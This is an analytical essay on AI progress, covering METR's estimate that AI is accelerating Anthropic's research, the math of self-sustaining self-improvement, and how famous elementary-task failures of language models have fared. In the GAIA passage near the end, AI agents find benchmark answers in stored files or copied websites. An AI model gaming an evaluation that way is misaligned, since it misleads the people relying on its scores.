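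The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make an ordinary year look fast, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate gains in real work.

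Outsiders can't examine the rest of the case because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the removed material included "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

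The evidence doesn't fit very well with the suspicion that Anthropic was advertising its own speed because it was about to sell shares to the public. METR judged that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also takes no payment for its evaluations, though it relies on AI companies for access.

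Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once the acceleration reaches a threshold, so its exact size matters. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the threshold as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with the increase plausibly due to AI. In August Anthropic reported a factor below 2. METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez). METR also found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that July's models had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic accepts in its latest share filing that it has now crossed it. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the measurement can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a company that waits for 2 before acting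 is relying on precision it doesn't have.

### Rival explanations of the speed-up

Ord reads the same scores as showing an acceleration by a factor of only 1.4. According to Rodriguez, Ord points out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. If a score normally rises 10 points a year and one unusually large model adds 5 more, the score rises 15 points that year, or 1.5 times the old rate, even if nothing else has sped up. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR relied mainly on other evidence, now redacted. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot weigh his reply against Ord's objection without seeing that evidence.

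In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation, that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Each company's scores sped up once, to about twice their earlier pace, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. This would explain why the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, and it fits METR's view that causes other than AI assistance were important in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's claim that AI assistance had become the main cause by October 2026, though little of the evidence for that is public. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced.

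With revenue, too, it is hard to tell general progress from catching up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in early 2026, but asks whether the company can keep growing so quickly once it has no more market share to take from OpenAI.

Staff productivity is also a poor guide because it is hard to measure. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) inferred from that figure that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided that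 the new code was as good as the old, but others at METR disagreed.

Even if a figure for the gain in researchers' output is correct, AI progress won't speed up by the same amount, because experiments still need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up researchers' labour fourfold would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. By that estimate, if AI is the main cause of the twofold acceleration that METR estimates, its effect on researchers' work must be very large.

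### Faster progress and self-sustaining progress

A company can double its pace of progress without accelerating further. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to produce another improvement at least as large. Suppose better models raise the speed of research by 10 percentage points, and each further round of models adds 80% as much as the round before. The gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, approaching a total of 50 points. If each round instead adds 120% as much as the last, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and they keep growing until something else limits them.

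*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) works out a general version of this condition, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further research gets harder. It warns that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. METR's factor of about 2 is compatible with either case.

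*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives what it calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate of the strength of each feedback loop, made by multiplying the elasticities around the loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The paper concludes that the loops were not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but seemed to be getting stronger. Cunningham works at METR, so this is not an outsider's dismissal. The calculation came out in September, before METR published its assessment.

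Forecasts of a much faster takeoff assume that the loops have passed that point, or soon will. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, which gives some support to the assumption that the acceleration will compound. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study and wasn't confident in its final view.

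In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that the measured trends exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He finds that the length of the real research tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend line implied when extended. Google's data also showed shorter tasks and messier work than the benchmarks suggest. He attributes this to a selection effect, because benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and much real work can't be marked that way.

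His data come from OpenAI and Google and contain little or nothing from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. They can't refute METR's findings about Anthropic, so both may be right. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, which shows up on research benchmarks, from broad ability at economically valuable work, and say the first could improve without the second. In that case, a trend line for one would be a poor forecast of the other. The danger premise therefore depends on which kind of ability the harm requires. Breaking into a computer may be closer to a benchmark task than running a research project is, because it has a clear sign of success.

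### How dated forecasts have turned out

The seven-month doubling time was itself a forecast that can now be checked. On METR's revised tasks, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 121 minutes. Growth at the long-run rate would have brought the best models to nearly six hours by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The forecast was too low by a factor of two, though some of that gap could be noise, given margins of error as wide as those for Opus 4.5.

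*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence follows within a few years. Whether events are ahead of the scenario or behind it depends on the measure. Rodriguez notes that it put a doubling in the speed of AI research in early 2027, so METR's finding would place events a few months ahead. Naam measures progress by the length of real tasks that AI completes and finds events well behind the scenario, with the gap growing. Neither comparison is much of a test of the scenario's later predictions, whose dates have not yet arrived.

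Forecasters have also underestimated progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies these risks, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and said after METR's assessment that he had been seriously wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, found that experts underestimated gains on AI benchmarks. The professional forecasters also expected too little progress on MMLU in 2022.

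Yet on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the expected dates for AGI have moved later. This is consistent with the experts' record if models have improved faster than expected on tests but more slowly than expected at the broad, reliable work that people associate with general intelligence. That record is therefore a weak reason to move every forecast of AGI earlier, since someone who underestimates next year's benchmark scores may still expect AI to be able to do most jobs sooner than it will.

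## Failures on elementary tasks and how they have fared

Many of the best-known experiments behind the critique date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Researchers have since tested newer models on some of the same tasks, and the results vary widely by task.

### The sibling puzzle

Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) gave the leading models of the time four versions of this puzzle that differed only in the numbers, and ran each at least 30 times. GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%. Most models scored below 20%, and some that did well on MMLU never got it right.

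The average scores hide large differences between versions of the problem. GPT-4 almost always solved the version with four brothers and one sister but almost never the one with four sisters and one brother, though both need the same reasoning. Nezhurina and colleagues also asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many brothers Alice's sister has, and most models got nearly all of these right. So the models could understand the sentence, do the sum and work out that Alice is a girl, but they couldn't reliably combine these steps. Stating that Alice is female, which the word "she" already implies, raised the average scores.

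In 2024 these failures were good evidence against strong claims about reasoning. Only the largest models did much better than guessing, so the failures didn't show that scale was useless.

Models trained to reason at length then improved on the result. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that mid-sized reasoning models clearly beat the largest conventional ones on puzzles of this kind. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did best, and their scores varied much less between variations of a puzzle. Scores still varied widely for smaller models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. Even the best models of 2024 scored close to zero on a version with a more complicated family, according to *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025). Nobody seems to have published results on either version for 2026 models.

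### Irrelevant details in school arithmetic

By 2024, leading models had nearly mastered GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, suspected that the models had partly memorised it. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each, changing only the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 87% to 79%. The researchers suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

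That result has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models with a method that does not treat 50 versions of one problem as independent. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder, and adjusting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Even in the original data, GPT-4o's score fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%.

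Mirzadeh and colleagues found a much bigger effect in their second experiment, where they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a little smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

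| Model | Names and numbers changed | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Including eight worked solutions to the same problem without the extra clause in the prompt didn't recover the lost accuracy. When another problem gave today's prices for school supplies and mentioned that they had been 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off the bill.

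Some items are less clear than these two. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and the expected answer ignores the donation. A person, too, might well subtract the donated food. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the models with what one would expect of a schoolchild but give no scores for schoolchildren.

Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the irrelevant-clause test, and nobody seems to have retested current frontier models on it. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* still uses the kiwi problem to illustrate how uneven today's AI is, though the models that got it wrong came out in 2024.

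Newer experiments with other kinds of distraction have had mixed results. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on a four-step deduction hidden among irrelevant rules. Most coped with 32 irrelevant rules, and two relatively small models made no mistakes even with 128. But the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell to 65% with 64. The amount of distraction may matter less than how closely it resembles the question, as the detail about the five small kiwis does. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models became less accurate as the irrelevant material got more similar to the question, even though they reasoned for longer.

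### Familiar problems with a changed condition

A model that has seen a problem many times may give the usual solution even to an altered version. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested this with subtly altered school-level problems. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% on the originals and 30% on the altered ones, and GPT-4.5 went from 96% to 23%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning step by step, scored lowest of the three on the originals, at 79%, but highest on the altered problems, at 49%.

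*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested newer models on riddles with the trick removed. In an old riddle, for instance, a man walks through heavy rain without getting his hair wet because he is bald. An invented example of such a change is to add that he was under a roof the whole time, which makes the roof the correct explanation.

| Model | Original riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% |
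| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |

Google's models improved greatly from one generation to the next, while OpenAI's newer model did no better than its older one. GPT-5.4 looked for a clever answer in about two-thirds of the cases with no trick, compared with about 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone who had tested only one company's models would have misjudged what 2026 models could do.

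The question that got the most attention in early 2026 was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash your car. You have to drive, because the car needs to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through his company Opper's gateway. He reported in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, posted as felix089, that only 11 answered correctly on the first try and five did so in all ten further runs. GPT-5 was right in seven of the ten runs, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none.

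Wunderlich also asked 10,000 people the question, and about 70% chose to drive. GPT-5 thus did about as well as the average respondent, though people taking an online survey may not be trying very hard. The question is also slightly ambiguous, because it doesn't say where the car is. Some models that had failed answered correctly once the prompt mentioned a trick. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll, 36 of 49 models still recommended walking. In another Opper poll, 22 models recommended walking, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and 12 recommended driving.

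### Facts learned in one direction

The reversal curse is a failure of memory. A model that reads "A is B" in pretraining is trained to predict B after A, but not A after B. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the question followed the order of the training text, but its accuracy was 0.1% when the order was reversed.

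The next test used real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Part of this gap may come from training models not to give out personal information, but Meta's Llama models, which didn't have that training, had the same weakness.

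The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. GPT-4 easily inferred "B is A" when given "A is B", so the experiments do not show that it couldn't follow the logic.

By early 2026 the gap had narrowed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in the usual direction and 74% in reverse. These questions differed from the celebrity ones, so one can't subtract one gap from the other. On the paper's multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models and was easier for nine. Models evidently store the connection in both directions, in some form, but have trouble retrieving it. The original claim that models fail to learn that B is A therefore looks too strong.

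Letting a model reason for longer is not a complete remedy. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reasoning helps a model use information it already has, but does not guarantee that it can retrieve a fact it learned in the other direction. Changing the training may help more. The method in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) raised accuracy on reversed facts to 50% in one test, compared with near zero under ordinary training.

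Researchers still cite old examples. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey published the same month, illustrates the reversal curse with GPT-4's 2023 answer about Tom Cruise.

In October 2026, *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* found a related weakness even when the models had all the facts they needed. It gave two flagship GPT models chains of statements such as "the cup is in front of the plate", then reworded them into equivalents such as "the plate is behind the cup". The models scored between 93% and 96% with the original wording. Shuffling the statements made little difference, but rewording all of them lowered the scores to between 80% and 84%. Those scores are still high, but a person who understands "behind" shouldn't lose more than ten points to a change of wording.

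### Counting letters

For a year or two, the most famous elementary failure was that chatbots could not say how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model receives the word as a few tokens, each represented by a number that doesn't spell out the letters. A person who had only ever seen a word as a symbol would have the same difficulty counting its letters.

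Tokens are probably only part of the reason. *CharBench* (2025) found an average accuracy of 50.3% on tasks about the characters in a text. In the counting tasks, accuracy depended much more on how often the letter occurred than on how the word was split into tokens, so the models also seem to be bad at counting. *SyntaxBench* (2026) offers a way to separate the two causes by comparing English with random strings. Tokenizers cut random strings into shorter pieces, averaging 1.9 characters instead of 3.2, so random strings should be easier if tokens are the main obstacle.

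A paper's date can mislead because the models it tests may be older. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) calls letter counting a systematic weakness, with accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing. But the models it names, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, all came out in 2024, and its detailed examples are small models with about 3 billion parameters.

The most advanced models now answer the strawberry question correctly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025, ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still sometimes failed on slight variations, such as an extra r in the word or a made-up word. Its evidence is a few hand-picked conversations, which give no error rate, though the paper notes that they were not hard to find. A model that can run code can avoid the problem with a one-line program.

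### Clocks and other visual tasks

Many models that accept images have trouble telling the time. *Lost in Time* (2025) tested seven models on simple clock faces set to each full hour. Only one misread 12:00, but all seven, including GPT-4o and o1, got 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00 wrong.

A few months later Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, found that GPT-4.1 was making progress but generalised poorly to clocks of unusual design. They suspected that its training data contained too few clocks showing different times. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found an error that fits this explanation. GPT-5 answered "10:10", the time that watches in advertisements nearly always show, for more than 20% of photographs of real clocks. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so for 73%, although hardly any of the clocks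 showed that time.

By November 2026, researchers trusted newer models enough to use them to read clocks. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, alongside a specialised program, to check whether computer-generated clocks were legible by reading the time from them. This hints at improvement but doesn't measure how often the models are right.

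The largest gap between people and 2026 frontier models is in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026). Its 17 visual tasks, with five items each, include counting the separate loops in a tangle, the regions in a drawing and the faces inside a boundary. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six frontier models, GPT-5.5, solved nine of the 85 items (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved three items. All the models ran at their highest effort settings, so a lack of thinking time probably doesn't explain the low scores.

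The study was small, with five items per task and three human participants, and the researchers presumably chose tasks they expected to be hard for models. But sampling error could not plausibly account for a gap of 85 points. Different models also tended to succeed on different items, so some of the few successes may have been luck. The test predates the models released that autumn.

### Easy items and long puzzles

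In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues examined whether models stop making mistakes on easy items as they grow. They compared smaller and larger members of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, and matched the results with people's judgements of difficulty. The larger and more heavily trained models were right more often overall, but even on the easiest items people could not count on them to be right every time. They also often gave wrong answers where earlier models had avoided answering.

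The newest model in that comparison was GPT-4, and no one seems to have repeated it with models from 2025 or 2026. Results on the car wash question and the visual exam suggest that recent models still fail some easy items, though neither test ranks items by difficulty the way Zhou and colleagues did.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple researchers including Mirzadeh published in June 2025, tested reasoning models on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with few discs, but their accuracy fell to zero at around ten. Near that point they also began to reason less, although they had room to continue. Giving them the solution method didn't help much.

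Alex Lawsen argued in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the experiment partly measured how much a model can write. A tower of n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, and the researchers required models to list every move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens, at ten per move |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

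The models could write at most 64,000 tokens. If each move took ten tokens, which is a rough guess, no model could have finished the puzzle with 13 discs, however well it understood it. Lawsen reported that models could write a short program that solved it with 15 discs. He also found that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the test had no solution, so every model was bound to fail them.

On the same rough figures, though, the list of moves for ten discs fits easily within the limit. Output limits therefore explain the failures on the tallest towers but not the start of the collapse, unless the length of a full answer led the models to stop before they reached the limit. It is also doubtful that the task is elementary. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves for ten discs without a mistake, and most would want to use a computer.

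### From failed olympiad proofs to a gold medal

Critics also used models' failures on olympiad problems, which are not elementary, as evidence of a basic inability to reason. In spring 2025, researchers gave leading models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad shortly after the contest, before solutions could have entered the training data. Experts graded the full proofs, not only the final answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and all the others scored under 5%. Fodor cited this result in his critique of benchmark scores.

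The test was fair and, at the time, strong evidence. The same models had done very well on competitions scored only on a final number, where a model can reach the right answer through a bad argument.

About four months later, in July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its model's work.

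Publicly available models were still well behind. Independent graders gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, again the best of those they tested, about 31% on the same six problems, too low for a bronze medal. A critic who tested only released products that month would have found most of the old weakness still there, although two companies already had systems that had overcome it. Part of the difference was probably inference compute, which the companies could use freely on six problems.

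### The ARC-AGI series

The ARC-AGI tests are the clearest case of researchers looking for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. In the first two, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its border. The puzzles need almost no knowledge, and each has its own rule, so memorised answers help little.

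The first test dates from 2019, and language models did poorly on it for five years. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored over 75%, and later models have nearly mastered the test.

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, after checking that at least two people could solve every puzzle. The best models scored about 3% in May 2025 and about 95% by September 2026. Any argument from the 3% score that reasoning models had not really learned to generalise lasted little more than a year.

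ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. According to ARC Prize, the best frontier model scored 0.5% at release, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

Astra's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it can remember. ARC Prize got 62.7% with its standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores. The higher score suggests that much of the remaining gap came from how the model kept track of a long game rather than from an inability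 to work out the rules.

### Where the cases stood in late 2026

| Task | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved by later models** | | |
| ARC-AGI | GPT-4o, about 5% (2024) | About 98% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | About 95% (September 2026) |
| Olympiad proofs | 25% at best (spring 2025) | 83%, by unreleased models (July 2025) |
| **Reduced** | | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
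| Sibling puzzle | GPT-4o 65%, most models under 20% (2024) | Better and steadier in o1-preview and o3-mini (2025) |
| Reversed facts | GPT-4: 79% forwards, 33% in reverse (2023) | GPT-5: 83% forwards, 74% in reverse, on other questions |
| Counting letters | Wrong count for "strawberry" | Usual question solved, variants still failing (November 2025) |
| Riddles without the trick | Gemini 2.5 Pro 48% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 91%, but GPT-5.4 only 44% (2026) |
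| **Persisting** | | |
| Counting loops, regions and faces | No earlier test | 10.6% at best, people 96% (July 2026) |
| Statements reworded in reverse | 93–96% before rewording | 80–84% after rewording (October 2026) |
| Car wash question | 11 of 53 models right (early 2026) | 12 of 34 models right in a later poll |
| Reading clocks | All seven models wrong at 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00 (February 2025) | GPT-5 answers "10:10" for over 20% of real clocks (October 2025) |
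| **Not retested on newer models** | | |
| Irrelevant clause in arithmetic | GPT-4o 63%, o1-preview 77% (2024) | |
| Altered school problems | o1 30% (April 2025) | |
| Mistakes on easy items | No error-free level of difficulty up to GPT-4 (2024) | |
| Tower of Hanoi written out in full | Zero at around ten discs (June 2025) | |

A task can move into the first group either because models have gained the ability or because developers have trained them on the question. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* presents conversations from January 2026 as evidence that companies had trained recent models specifically on the strawberry question. That would explain why a misspelling brought the error back. The Yale Review describes a similar problem with GPT-4, which did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

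The olympiad and ARC-AGI results are harder to explain in this way. The olympiad problems were new when the models attempted them, and ARC Prize verifies scores on unpublished puzzles. Developers can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, and because ARC-AGI gets so much attention, they have more incentive to do that than to teach a model to count tangled loops.

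## What a failure on an elementary task says about a projection

A critic who cites a failure on an elementary task as a reason to distrust a projection usually relies on four assumptions:

1. The model failed because it lacks an ability, and not because of how the tester posed the task.
2. The ability is as basic for a machine as for a person, so its absence casts doubt on harder abilities.
3. Later models will lack it too.
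4. If a later model passes the test, its developer has fixed the published items and left the weakness in place.

Each assumption holds for some failures and not for others.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, its use on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. They object that AI researchers readily use the distinction to discount good scores but seldom consider that a model with the ability may still score badly.

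According to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out that even a model that counted perfectly would miscount the r's if it didn't know how many were in the first token.

A tester can check for such an obstacle by changing the format. Most models of 2024 answered "2" when asked directly how many r's are in "strawberry". But *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that ChatGPT gave the right answer if the user first had it list the letters in order. So it could spell the word and count to three, but did not combine the two without help. OpenAI's o1-preview combined them without help in about 22 seconds.

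*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) found that GPT-4o miscounted the r's in 15.25% of 7,790 words, an error rate too high for a spelling checker. The cause of the errors makes no difference to a user, but it matters to a forecaster. If the format is the obstacle, a better prompt or a simple tool can remove it quickly, while a missing ability may require new training methods.

Sometimes the obstacle lies outside the model. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public table of test results, found that its AI agent had failed every task with an Excel file because the software around the model lacked a component. Anyone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models couldn't read spreadsheets.

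The distinction can also be abused, because a model's defenders can always claim that it has an ability it didn't show. They should have to name the change that reveals it. One method, from *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), is to compare the probabilities a model gives to different sentences instead of reading the answer it writes. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a case where this could help. A model that cannot reply in the format of a test about other people's false beliefs may still give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one. Outsiders can rarely do this with frontier models, because companies seldom give them access to the probabilities.

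### Elementary for people and for machines

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that programmers could fairly easily make a computer play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but that giving it a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a think tank's guide for policymakers, cites this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, to show that AI's abilities were uneven before language models existed. The usual explanation is that seeing and walking only feel easy, because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while arithmetic feels hard because people have had to learn it recently and deliberately.

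"Elementary" describes how easy a task is for people, and the same task may not be easy for a language model. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested models on simple questions about the letters in 500 random words. The models did hardly any better on these than on MMLU, which includes college-level subjects, or on grade-school math problems, although a person would find the letter questions much easier than either.

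Failure on an elementary task is weaker evidence of general inability in a model than in a child. A child who can't count the letters in a word probably can't do algebra, because people learn those skills in that order, and teachers know what usually goes with a child's wrong answer. The Yale Review argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. It also warns against giving models tests such as the bar exam, which were designed for people who haven't memorised a large part of the internet. The same warning applies to tests designed for children.

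Jaggedness is thus a good argument against inferring from an olympiad gold medal that a model can do ordinary office work, but it gives no reason to think that any particular ability is out of reach. A critic who uses it to argue both points contradicts himself.

A more serious version of the argument is about learning. The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is fundamental. If he is right, developers have to train for each ability largely separately, and progress will come mainly in the abilities they target. That would weaken a projection of general intelligence much more than a projection about programming, where developers focus most of their effort.

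Failing an elementary task also matters directly when a harder task includes it. For example, a system that misreads dials can't inspect a power station, even if it reasons well about turbines.

Critics sometimes overrate people, too. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. The car wash question is an example, since about 30% of the people surveyed got it wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the set-up of a comparison can also be unfair, because people may get instructions and practice trials while models get neither.

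### Snapshots and slopes

A projection is a claim that scores rise as models grow or as time passes, and a single score is compatible with almost any rate of improvement. The first scores on ARC-AGI-2 accurately measured what models could do at the time, but no one could have inferred from them how soon models would nearly master the benchmark.

A critic needs results from the same test across several generations of models to challenge a projection's slope. The riddles with the trick removed nearly meet that requirement. OpenAI's score stayed at around 45%, which is evidence that its newer model still had the problem. But Google's score nearly doubled over one generation, so the failure was not a limit of language models as such.

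A score that stays at 45% from one model to the next is stronger evidence against progress than one that stays at zero, which can hide steady improvement, as in the ten-step task. This assumes the test is large enough. With only 100 items, random variation can easily hide a true gain of ten points between two models.

The force of the objection also depends on what the critic holds constant. If a failure persisted as models grew but disappeared when developers changed the training method, that would refute the claim that scale alone fixes it, but not a forecast that some model will have the ability by 2029. The danger premise requires only a forecast of that kind.

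### Narrow repairs and doubtful benchmarks

Once a failure becomes famous, developers have a reason to fix that exact question. Testers can check how far the fix extends by writing new questions of the same kind, and then questions that need the same skill in a different form. The fix for the strawberry question failed this check, since slight variations could still produce the error.

Successes should get the same check. A benchmark is valid if it measures the ability it is meant to measure, and The Yale Review gives a medical example of an invalid one. In 2018, researchers reported that a neural network could tell malignant skin lesions from harmless ones with high accuracy. The network relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often placed one beside malignant lesions.

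The Princeton researchers had similar trouble with GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants. Agents could find the answers in a file stored alongside the task or on websites that had copied the benchmark, and the researchers found many cases of agents going straight to such a site. Errors in benchmark tasks can also make models look worse than they are. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service simulation, and accuracy rose clearly once the Princeton team left those tasks out.

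CFG argues that policymakers needn't rely on benchmarks, because researchers have compared AI with professionals. In one study, doctors diagnosed 74% of cases correctly on their own and 76% with AI help, while the AI alone got 90%. That is better evidence than an exam score, but the doctors and the AI worked from case reports, so someone had already examined the patient and decided which facts to write down.

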